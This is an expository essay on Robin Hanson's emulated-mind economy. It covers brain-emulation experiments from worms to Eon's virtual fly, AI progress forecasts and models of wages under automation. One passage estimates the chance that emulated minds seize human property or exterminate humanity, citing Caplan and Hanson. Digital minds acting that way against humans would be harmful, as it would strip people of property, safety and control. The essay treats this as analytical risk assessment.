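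How well a cap worked would depend on timing. As long as one em needed as much hardware as a large data centre, inspectors would only have to watch a few sites. Later, they could miss a thousand ems in a warehouse, but they could hardly overlook a city that took in huge volumes of iced water. The political difficulty would grow faster than the technical one. Once a few em cities produced most of the world's wealth, the cap would need the consent of governments that ems ran or paid for.

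### Humans as retirees

Hanson expects few humans to earn wages, except by serving other humans who want a human to do the work. Those with no assets, charity or government support would probably starve. The rest would live far from the em cities, on the returns from their land, shares and patents.

If investments doubled every month along with the economy, $10,000 would become about $41 million in a year. Hanson expects humans to do somewhat worse because they would invest less skilfully than ems and spend more of their income. If their wealth doubled only every two months, $10,000 would become $640,000 in a year, but the human share of all wealth would fall to a sixty-fourth of what it had been.

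Caplan thinks "insignificant" is the wrong word for humans who own most of an economy, just as it would be wrong for a car company's shareholders, who don't build the cars. In a comment on Caplan's review, Hanson asked how much control the shareholders of public companies really have. Human owners would have even less, because their em managers would live through a thousand years between annual meetings.

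All of this assumes that ems respect human property. Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that they would treat humans as people now treat the retired, who own a great deal and do little work. People have reasons not to rob pensioners: it would frighten other property owners, and most people have retired relatives. Ems would have similar reasons for restraint if they shared courts, banks and governments with humans. Alexander adds that em retirees would also be slow and live on savings, so they might join humans in defending property rights.

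Comparing humans in an em economy to today's retirees leaves out important differences. As Hanson admits, workers today expect to retire, while no em expects to become human. Pensioners also make up a large share of voters, and they live at the same speed as their children. Foragers, whom farmers and then industry displaced almost everywhere, may be a better precedent for a slow minority outside the main economy. They rarely had property rights that farmers' courts would enforce, which is a good reason to take seriously Hanson's advice to mix human and em institutions from the start.

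Caplan tried to put a number on the danger. If each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he wrote, the risk over a human year is around 40%. That requires about 100 generations. At 1,000 times human speed, with 25 subjective years to a generation, there would be only 40:

$$1-0.995^{40}\approx18\%$$

The 0.5% is a guess, and the risk could change over time. Caplan expects it to rise as ems develop a separate identity and stop needing anything from humans. But ems don't die off as human generations do. Many would remember a human childhood, and working copies could still have parents or children living at human speed.

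After debating Hanson, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson gave a 30% chance that ems would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%. Even a much smaller chance would be alarming, and Hanson offers no assurance about what happens after the em era ends a year or two later.

Caplan thinks humans would be safe if ems were docile and in serious danger if they were like people. He predicts that ems would be docile, which is reassuring for humans if he is right. Hanson's picture of ambitious workers with families and loyalties of their own is more attractive, but it gives humans more to fear.

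### Whether it would be a good world

Hanson says he aims to describe the em world, not to make readers like it, but he argues that it would have much to recommend it. Ems would never be hungry or ill, and their leisure would be spectacular. They would come from people who love their work, and he cites evidence that productive people tend to be happier. If a life counts as good when the person living it finds it worthwhile, trillions of such lives would add up to far more good than the present world contains.

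The testimony of ems would be less reliable than it sounds, though. Each copy of Hanson's plumber remembers a life of mostly leisure, although the copies together spend nearly all their hours working. An em asked about her life would describe the days she remembered, which would include hardly any of the days when copies like her worked and then ended. A survey would therefore miss nearly all of the tedium if the work was tedious, though this wouldn't matter much if the work was enjoyable.

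Employers would copy people who approve of hard lives, and this selection further weakens the testimony, as it does with ems' relaxed attitude to ending spurs. Alexander accepts that a world of people happy to work eighteen hours a day is hard to criticise on utilitarian grounds, but he would still resist it. He compares it to *Brave New World*, which also has full employment and plenty of food, and says he would defend his own values even if they are provincial and arbitrary.

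Alexander's deeper worry is where competition leads. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers want to support their families, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software because it is cheaper. Banks run by algorithms replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that supply other automated companies. Every step raises profits, but the final economy, though vast, benefits nobody. Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, and sees the em world as an early stage of it.

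He thinks control over an em's sense of reward could complete the change. An employer with that control could make any task feel wonderful, and the worker would never want to think about anything else. He considers this worse than slavery, because a slave can still wish to be free.

Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that Alexander undervalues work. Alexander has a demanding job as a psychiatrist and writes long essays in his spare time, so he is the kind of person who would be worth copying in an em economy, with little alteration. Many of the people we most admire are workaholics, and Hanson sees no reason why similar ems would have empty lives.

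This is persuasive about ems like Alexander, who choose projects, argue with friends and care how things turn out, but it doesn't address the worker whose employer controls the reward. The two cases differ in whether the worker's interest in the job responds to anything about the job. Hanson's optimism therefore depends on his economic claim that curiosity, friendship and a wandering mind will remain profitable. If employers find a cheaper way to get the same work, nothing else in his scenario protects those qualities.

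Even if ems were happy, it would be hard to decide how to share resources between them and humans. Alexander imagines a rich human buying a cheeseburger for a sum that could keep thousands of ems in luxury for their whole lives. If those ems are conscious and each counts as much as a human, it is hard to justify the cheeseburger, and eventually hard to justify leaving humans any more than they need to survive. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom argued more generally that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that honouring them naively could be a disaster for humans. They recommended deciding in advance which kinds of digital mind to create, which is much easier before anyone can copy them.

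## From the worm to the fruit fly, experiments of 2011 to 2026

Hanson's economy and Koene's hopes both depend on turning a scan of a brain into a model that behaves like the brain's owner. So far researchers have tried this mainly on small animals. The obvious place to start was *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons.

### Why 302 neurons are still a problem

Biologists published the first map of the worm's nervous system in 1986. The work took 15 years because their computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory and they had to trace the neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. The map has about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, where current flows directly from cell to cell. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, it was a composite of five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male.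 Biologists have since mapped about ten individual worms, but nobody has built a model that does everything a worm does.

The maps don't show how strong each connection is, and they don't directly show whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell, since that depends on the cell's receptors. Most worm neurons also don't fire spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, so a modeller has to know how much signal each cell passes on at every voltage. Electrodes can measure this, but only in one or a few cells at a time, in an immobilised, dissected worm.

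Worm neurons also send many signals outside their synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can drift to distant cells, and biologists have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses often differed from what the wiring predicted, because of chemicals released outside the synapses.

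David Dalrymple's Nemaload project (2011 to 2013) aimed to gather the missing data with optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off. It ended without an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to immature tools. For example, a crawling worm bends constantly, which made each neuron hard to track. In one later study, researchers followed about 150 head neurons in freely moving worms, but for only 16 minutes per animal and at fewer than two images a second.

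OpenWorm, a volunteer project that also began in 2011, combines models of ion channels, neurons and muscles with a simulated body, and uses measurements from other species where the worm's own are missing. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals go only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't feel its surroundings, follow a smell or learn. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, connects the brain, body and surroundings in both directions, and moves in a realistic zigzag.

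In 2024, Simeon and colleagues instead trained general-purpose neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks, which simulate the worm but do not emulate it, could predict a worm's neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead.

Koene criticised the Blue Brain Project for blending data from many animals. The project filled gaps in its data with averages and used statistical rules to decide which model cells to connect. Its best-known model, from 2015, represents about 31,000 neurons in a small piece of young rat cortex. More detail would not make the model a copy of any one rat's cortex, because the data never included the wiring that held each rat's memories.

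### A fruit fly brain with one adjustable number

A fruit fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet a very simple model of it has made some impressively accurate predictions. The model starts from FlyWire, a map of one female's brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* describes the map, which covers the central brain and both optic lobes. The proofreading took about 33 person-years, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

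Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used the map to model 127,400 neurons. They took the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, and its sign from a prediction of which chemical the sending neuron releases. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties. In their equations, $v_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$ and $g_i$ is the input it is receiving:

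$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=\frac{g_i-(v_i-V_{\text{rest}})}{T}\qquad\frac{dg_i}{dt}=-\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

Without input, the voltage drifts back to its resting value $V_{\text{rest}}$ of −52 millivolts over a time $T$ of about 20 milliseconds. The input itself fades faster, with $\tau$ equal to 5 milliseconds. When neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps by:

$$w_{ji}=\pm\,0.275\text{ mV}\times n_{ji}$$

where $n_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$ and the sign is negative for an inhibitory neuron. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, neuron $i$ fires and resets. Modellers call this a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire. The 0.275 is the only number that the team adjusted. The other electrical values came from earlier studies.

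The team tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

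They then used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make MN9 fire when activated on their own, and checked the predictions in living flies with optogenetics:

| | Proboscis segment lifted | No movement |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted none | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Predicting no movement every time would have scored 87%, because most types cause none. More impressively, the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do cause movement and wrongly predicted movement for only one other type.

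Some of the model's other predictions were surprising. Biologists had thought that taste neurons known as Ir94e attracted flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Both predictions were correct. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses, so a person reading the wiring diagram might well have expected both to activate it strongly. The model predicted that only the first group would, and recordings confirmed this.

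Many neurons in a living fly fire all the time, but every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a model neuron usually has no effect. This may explain why the model wrongly predicted that activating a neuron type called Phantom would do nothing. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron and so frees the feeding circuit from inhibition. The model also failed to predict the role of a type called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides.

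These results suggest that a model can leave out much of the biology, at least for short reactions such as extending the proboscis. They are compatible with the worm results because Randi and colleagues measured signals throughout the worm's head, whereas Shiu and colleagues chose two well-studied circuits and mostly asked whether a particular neuron would respond or a movement would occur. Shiu and colleagues expect their model to do badly where neuropeptides or constant inhibition are important.

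The map also came from a fly that wasn't used in the experiments. The model could predict the behaviour of other flies because their feeding circuits are so similar. That is useful for biology, but the tests couldn't show whether the model had captured anything specific to the scanned fly.

### The complete male nervous system

FlyWire leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps the brain and nerve cord of one male together. It appeared as a preprint in October 2025, and *Cell* published the final version on 3 September 2026.

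The map has 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. Seven electron microscopes took 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue, and proofreading took about 44 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron:

$$\frac{44\times2{,}000\text{ hours}}{166{,}691}\approx0.53\text{ hours}$$

The neurons are nearly all there, but many of their connections are not. Software found 312 million places where a neuron receives a signal. For only 40.1% of these could the team assign both the sending and the receiving side to a proofread neuron, which leaves:

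$$0.401\times312\text{ million}\approx125\text{ million connections}$$

This agrees with the figure in *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). A model can partly make up for the missing connections by strengthening the rest, as long as every neuron has lost a similar share. If some neurons have lost far more than others, one overall adjustment won't fix the errors. Earlier fly maps have similar gaps, but Shiu and colleagues still made good predictions with one of them, so models of simple circuits can work despite the gaps.

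Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the neurons to types in earlier maps of other flies, which helps explain why a model of one fly can predict the behaviour of another. On 8 June 2026, *Nature* published a separate map that also links a fly's nervous system to its body, which The Transmitter described in *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*. With maps like these, modellers can trace signals from the senses to the motor neurons within one animal. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, could not do this when it announced its virtual fly in March 2026.

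### Eon's virtual fly

In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the virtual fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". In a video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean itself when virtual dust builds up, and then eats. Hanson and Sandberg are among the company's advisers.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described how it worked. The company had combined Shiu and colleagues' brain model with an existing model of the fly's visual system and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory signals to the brain model, reads the activity of a few chosen neurons, and uses that activity to control the body. The body's movement then changes the sensory signals.

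| Behaviour | Input to the brain model | Neurons that control it | What the body model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and turning | Taste of nearby food | oDN1 for speed; DNa01 and DNa02 for turning | Leg movements and coordination |
| Cleaning the antennae | Virtual dust on touch sensors | Antennal descending neurons | Foreleg movements |
| Feeding | Sugar on the legs or proboscis | MN9 | Proboscis movement |
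| Escape | An object that looms larger | Giant fibre | Nothing yet; Eon hasn't connected it |

A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon uses only a few of them, and compares this to predicting a car's movement from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake. Eon also feeds the visual model's output into the brain model, but calls it "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

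The 91% figure seems to come from the 2024 paper, not from the virtual fly. Shiu and colleagues had compared 164 of their model's predictions with experiments, and 91% were correct, or 84% without the screen of 106 neuron types. The predictions covered things like which neurons respond to sugar or make the proboscis move. None of them tested how accurately a fly with a simulated body walks or finds food. A post promoting the video, quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gave 95% for the same brain model, which matches the result of the screen.

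Accounts of how Eon joined the parts also differ. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that the company had used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding good results. In its own, more specific account, Eon says its team chose by hand how strongly each brain signal would affect the body. The training was in the parts Eon borrowed, which were walking controllers that had learned to imitate real flies and a visual model that other researchers had trained to detect motion. Eon had not released the code connecting the brain to the body when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared, so outsiders could not check the details.

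### The digital sphinx

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington released a preprint about a virtual animal with a worm's brain and a fly's body, which they called a digital sphinx. They fed signals from the fly's body into a model of the worm's 302 neurons, and trained a separate neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The virtual animal walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and the sensory signals entered the worm's brain at random points.

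The worm's wiring contributed nothing specific to walking. It produced activity varied enough for the trained network to use, and random connections could probably have done the same. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that other researchers should therefore check whether a randomly connected brain could produce the same behaviour. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus suspected that a random network might also make NeuroMechFly walk if it were connected to the body in the same way as Eon's brain model.

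Eon's method differs from the sphinx's in that Eon set the links between brain and body by hand. But in both cases a trained component outside the brain model produced the realistic leg movements, so the movements aren't evidence that the brain model is accurate. Eon's case is stronger for the fly's choices, such as when to feed, because Shiu and colleagues had already shown that shuffling the connection strengths eliminates the model's response to sugar. Eon's account includes no similar test of the brain and body together.

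Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* compares the brain model to a switch that turns the body's ready-made routines on and off. It argues that a body that can already balance and walk will hide the brain model's mistakes, because it turns even a badly timed signal into a normal step. The virtual world is also so simple that the fly may have only one sensible action at each moment. The glowing neural activity in the video came from the visual model, which other researchers had built from a general template of the fly's visual circuits, not from one fly's wiring.

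Kenneth Hayworth, who worked on the male fly map and advised Eon, objected to the word "uploaded". In a post quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), he wrote that his most important advice had been not to claim an upload without very good evidence, and that Eon had ignored it. Hanson reposted the comment. In a longer statement, Hayworth accused the company of trying to "steal that future victory" from fly researchers. He thought the researchers still lacked precise measurements of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, which could take years or decades to collect.

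Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed. He told The Transmitter it was fair to say that the fly was "not a full blown copy", and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. In its technical account, Eon calls the fly a research and demonstration platform and says that it doesn't prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

The release of the male map in September 2026 led to many online videos in which fly brains seemed to play *Doom*, trade cryptocurrency or slice blocks in the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Mineault looked at the code behind several of them. The *Beat Saber* fly had learned a single track and barely used its vision, so it couldn't play any others. In other projects, people had attached a flexible trained network to the fly's wiring, or changed the strengths of its connections through training. As with the sphinx, success at the game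 is weak evidence about the fly.

### What a convincing test would involve

The Carboncopies Foundation, one of the critics, argues that an emulation should score well because its neurons fire in the same patterns as the animal's, even when the animal isn't performing a task. One of its examples is the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves round as the fly turns. A good emulation should have the same moving patch. Shiu and colleagues note that a similar integrate-and-fire model has already reproduced this pattern, so the test is feasible for at least one circuit.

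Models with different connections can produce the same activity under ordinary conditions, so a model that matches recordings may still have the wrong connections. Researchers can tell such models apart by disturbing the system. If neuron A normally fires just before neuron B, A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both. Silencing A should affect B only in the first case. Most of Shiu and colleagues' experiments were of this kind. They silenced six types of neuron that the model predicted were needed for drinking water, and five had the predicted effect. They also silenced five types that the model predicted weren't needed, and four made no difference. Eon could test its virtual fly this way by silencing neurons whose effect on walking nobody has yet measured in a living fly, and publishing its predictions before anyone does the experiment.

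The model should also change as the animal does. A real fly reacts differently to sugar when it is full, and it can learn to avoid a smell. Eon's fly has no hunger and no rules for changing its synapses, so it always reacts to the same taste in the same way, and Andregg acknowledges that it can't form long-term memories. To test learning, researchers could give a real animal and its emulation the same training and compare how quickly they learn and forget. Learning is hard to infer from a wiring map, which shows the brain at a single moment. But Januszewski and Jain describe recent work on the elephantnose fish in which researchers combined a wiring map with other data to explain how one circuit in the hindbrain learns to predict sensations.

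None of these tests would show that an emulation is a copy of a particular animal, which is what uploading requires. For that, researchers could use Sandberg and Bostrom's idea of training an insect before scanning it. Suppose they train some of ten flies to avoid a smell, choosing which ones by tossing a coin, and scan all ten. Another team, which doesn't know which flies had the training, then has to work it out from how the emulations react to the smell. The chance of getting all ten right by guessing is:

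$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10}\approx0.1\%$$

Success would be strong evidence that a scan can preserve a memory and that the model can use it. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the memory might depend on molecules the microscope can't detect, or the scan might contain the memory but the model might be too crude to use it. At the male map's 44 person-years per fly, proofreading alone would take 440 person-years for ten flies, although better software is reducing this.

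The field has no agreed set of tests for validating emulations. The Carboncopies Foundation held a workshop on the problem in 2025, with Shiu among the participants, and its main research project is now a Brain Emulation Challenge on validation. A shared test would help because developers currently choose their own measures of success, and readers can easily take a figure such as 91% as a measure of something nobody measured.

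### Zebrafish, mice and the timelines

Young zebrafish may be the best animals for testing whether an emulation reproduces a brain's internal activity. They are transparent, so a microscope can record neurons throughout the brain while the fish is alive, and the brain is small enough to map afterwards. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a preliminary version of Fish Fire&Wire, a dataset of the activity and wiring of one fish's brain. A modeller can build an emulation from the wiring and compare its activity with the recordings from the same fish, which nobody can do with FlyWire or the male map.

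| Animal | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Complete, about ten individuals | About half | Crawl and respond to simple stimuli |
| Young zebrafish | Whole brain imaged; proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch single spikes | Hold the eyes steady; follow moving scenery |
| Fruit fly | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands | Predict feeding, grooming and some visual responses |
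| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or 1% | Imitate pieces of cortex, partly with inferred wiring |

The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse brain comes from the visual cortex and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers have fully proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the next projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3% of the brain. Nobody can record every neuron in a living mouse, so researchers would have to work out the rules for inferring what its neurons do from their structure by studying smaller animals, such as zebrafish, in which they can measure both structure and activity.

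Eon has a much faster schedule. In March 2026, The Decoder reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years. If each neuron took as long to proofread as in the male fly, the mouse would need:

$$\frac{70{,}000{,}000}{166{,}691}\times44\approx18{,}500\text{ person-years}$$

PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain in proofreading speed would reduce this to about 220 person-years. A well-funded company could afford that, but the estimate is optimistic because many mouse neurons are far larger than a fly's. Eon would also have to image a volume thousands of times greater than the male fly's nervous system, and then find out how the neurons behave. Two years is not a realistic time in which to build an emulation that could pass the tests above. Eon might produce a rough model that moves a virtual mouse convincingly in that time, but as the sphinx shows, convincing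 movement would prove little.

Hayworth thought that even a wiring map of a whole mouse brain was probably a decade or more away, and that human uploading would take many decades and perhaps centuries. Andregg was vaguer about humans. Mindplex quotes him as saying that the timing depended on funding and that scanning was "a known engineering problem". But he named modelling neurons as the biggest uncertainty, and Hayworth also thinks this is what the field is missing. More money can buy microscopes and proofreaders, but neither man can say how long it will take to learn what each kind of neuron does.

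## AI arrives before emulation, 2016 to 2026

AI systems not based on brain scans began to do skilled paid work while neuroscientists were still trying to find out how a fly's neurons behave. *The Age of Em* assumes that ems come first. In the book's summary, Hanson expects other AI to be "less than halfway to human level abilities" when ems arrive, so employers would want em workers for a long time.

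### How Hanson estimated the pace of AI

Hanson relied on experienced AI researchers, whose accounts of progress in their own specialities implied that AI would take 200 to 400 years to reach human ability. He expected ems within about a century, by which time AI would have covered another 25% to 50% of the distance. This fits his estimate of "less than halfway".

Hanson expected ems within about a century. In that time, AI would cover another 25% to 50% of the distance to human-level ability, which fits his estimate of "less than halfway".

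The calculation assumes a constant speed, but the resources going into AI did not grow at a constant speed. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, note that chip performance doubles about every two years, while the computing power used in leading AI systems had doubled about every six months over the previous decade. Twenty years at the slower pace gives 10 doublings, and ten years at the faster pace gives 20:

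$$2^{10}\approx1{,}000\qquad\text{and}\qquad2^{20}\approx1{,}000{,}000$$

If every doubling took AI equally far, progress would have become four times as fast, and Hanson's estimate of 200 to 400 years would shrink to 50 to 100, but even that looks too slow. Either the later doublings achieved more than the earlier ones, or the researchers had misjudged how far AI had to go. They judged one speciality at a time, based on the methods then in use. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, later improved programming, translation and many other fields together.

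By 2026 AI was doing large pieces of professional work. The newsletter *AI 176 Part 1* describes a software porting job in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did work for about $165,000 that would have taken three years of top-level engineering. After a year of scepticism, many experts began predicting early in 2026 that an intelligence explosion was imminent, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*.

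### Why Hanson still expects ems to matter

Nobody can say for certain whether Hanson's forecast is right until ems exist, because it concerns the state of AI when they arrive. But for it to come true, AI would have to stay less than halfway to human ability until then, which is probably decades away.

Hanson judges AI by how much of the economy's work it does, not by tests. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed why chess and routine benchmarks predict AI's economic performance poorly, and why automation has grown steadily while computing power has grown exponentially. The conversation also covered reaching full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years and a possible pause in innovation lasting several centuries. Measured by the share of paid work that machines do, AI may still be less than halfway to human level. That measure is reasonable for a forecast about jobs, but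 it reacts slowly because firms can take years to reorganise around a technology that already works. AI could be well past halfway in ability before wages or employment show it.

This expectation of slow progress also shaped his view of the risks. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later.

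When GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, Hanson guessed in *When will computers be smarter than humans* that emulation was "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first. He also has a bet with Matthew Barnett on whether ems will come before "de novo AGI", human-level AI that engineers design without copying a brain. In *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, Barnett asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus who would win, and in October 2024 they gave Hanson a 3% chance. They gave a 1% chance to another of his predictions, that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025.

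Hanson has not dropped the scenario. In 2026 Hanson gave a talk with the book's title at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

Hanson's main argument that ems would matter even in a world with advanced AI dates from before language models were widely used. He argues that human minds compete badly with software partly because they run on biological hardware that hardly improves. Ems would run on the same hardware as other software, so they should win back many of the tasks that humans had recently lost. Hanson also thinks brains are unusually well-integrated software. Programmers build most software from separate modules, so it is faster to write but becomes obsolete sooner. He expected that matching brains at what they do best would take a very large investment.

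Hanson therefore thought the book would still apply if ems earned only 10% of world income soon after they appeared. He had originally given it at least a 5% chance of being a useful guide, but he raised this to 80% and offered to bet on it at even odds.

Hanson assumed that no single team would discover general AI through a few key insights, a scenario he called "pretty crazy". That assumption has held up fairly well, since several companies have built systems of similar ability and improved them step by step. But he also expected mental work, and the ways to automate it, to be so varied that ems could still compete for many jobs. One kind of AI system now handles a wide range of that work, so there may be fewer jobs in which ems could compete.

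*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one em would need 20,000 processors, which could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model. To justify using them, the em would have to be worth more than all of those copies. By the post's figures, the world's AI processors at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 ems if they did nothing else, or two for each of Hanson's thousand clans.

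Fast ems look even less likely on present hardware. A detailed brain model has to update its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the processors must finish one step before any can start the next. For an em at 1,000 times human speed, each step can last only:

$$\frac{100\text{ microseconds}}{1{,}000}=0.1\text{ microseconds}$$

A message between processors takes about ten times as long as that. The post puts the practical limit at about five times human speed. Hanson always expected ems to run on specialised hardware, which could be much faster and cheaper than this. But engineers can also specialise chips for other AI, so ems would not necessarily catch up.

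### Labour at the cost of running it

Much of Hanson's economics applies to any worker that an employer can copy, whether or not it began as a person. He argues that the supply of ems would grow until wages barely covered the cost of hardware. This argument fits AI more easily than ems, because nobody has to volunteer for a destructive scan or agree to be copied.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* uses a rate of $200 an hour for a senior professional. At that rate, three years of work on the porting job, at 2,000 hours a year, would cost $1.2 million. The Claude bill was about 14% of that. Cheap AI in one kind of work doesn't lower wages in general, however, because people can move to work that AI can't do. The effect on wages depends on how much of that work is left.

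Korinek and Suh divide all human work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one makes the others more valuable. Machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computing, and that amount keeps rising.

A simplified example shows what happens to wages. Suppose there is one unit of labour and $K$ units of machines, and machines can do a share $m$ of the tasks. If the tasks are fairly poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), the model gives a wage of:

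$$w=\frac{(1-m)^2}{\left(\dfrac{m^2}{K}+(1-m)^2\right)^2}\qquad\text{while } m<\frac{K}{K+1}$$

Once $m$ passes that limit, a worker is worth no more than one unit of machines, and the wage is 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 9 units of machines | Wage with 99 units of machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 18.5 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 30.3 |
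| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines do their tasks in large quantities, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages then fall as workers crowd into the few tasks left. With only nine units of machines, the fall begins well before machines can do everything. Building more machines postpones the fall but can't prevent it once machines can do every task.

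An em can do any mental task its original could, so cheap ems would take the economy almost straight to the bottom row. Other AI might stay in the middle rows for a long time, which could be very good for workers.

Korinek and Suh conclude that what happens to wages depends on whether there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be. If there is, machines eventually do all of them and wages collapse, however much people save. Wages can rise forever if there is no limit and enough very hard tasks remain. In a later version of the paper, they restate the second of these conditions as a requirement that automation proceed slowly enough.

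Korinek and Suh also simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. Output grows about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual case, while wages collapse. In another simulation, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they recover once people have built enough machines, because many hard tasks remain. Korinek and Suh also consider a society that reserves some jobs for humans, such as priest and judge, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything.

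### What a human would earn if AI could do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all valuable work, which is where Korinek and Suh's most worrying case ends. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at the same level while everything else grows. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, and hospitality may be supplementary. He shows that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves.

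A person can then earn no more than it would cost to replace them with computing:

$$W=A\times\text{CEU}$$

CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the computing needed to replicate the hardest work that a person with a given skill can do. $A$ is what one more unit of computing adds to output. If replicating an accountant's hardest work takes 20 processors that each rent for $2 an hour, the accountant's wage will settle at $40 an hour. People in supplementary jobs that have not been automated earn less than this limit, because otherwise it would be profitable to automate their jobs too.

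This is very close to Hanson's conclusion, but Restrepo is more optimistic about the level of wages. He finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AI. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so their work must be worth at least that much in an efficient economy.

Restrepo's result holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to outbid the AI economy for them, and its workers may end up poorer. Hanson's crowded em cities would compete for both. The result also concerns total wages, so some people can lose a great deal while others gain. Finally, Restrepo assumes that the computing needed for each kind of work eventually stops falling. In Hanson's growth model, machine workers keep getting cheaper, which lowers human wages. If programmers keep finding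 ways to do the same work with less computing, the accountant's $40 could fall to $4 and then lower.

The share of income that goes to human labour falls towards zero in either case, because computing keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. This could take a while. Restrepo cites estimates of $10^{21}$ operations a second for all the world's computers and $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ for one human brain. If replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain does, eight billion people are worth:

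$$8\times10^9\times(10^{16}\text{ to }10^{18})=8\times10^{25}\text{ to }8\times10^{27}\text{ operations per second}$$

The world's computing capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match this. If AI can do the same work with far less computing than a brain uses, the change will come much sooner.

Hanson's prediction that the wage share would rise in the em economy differs from this mainly because he counts payments for ems' hardware as wages.

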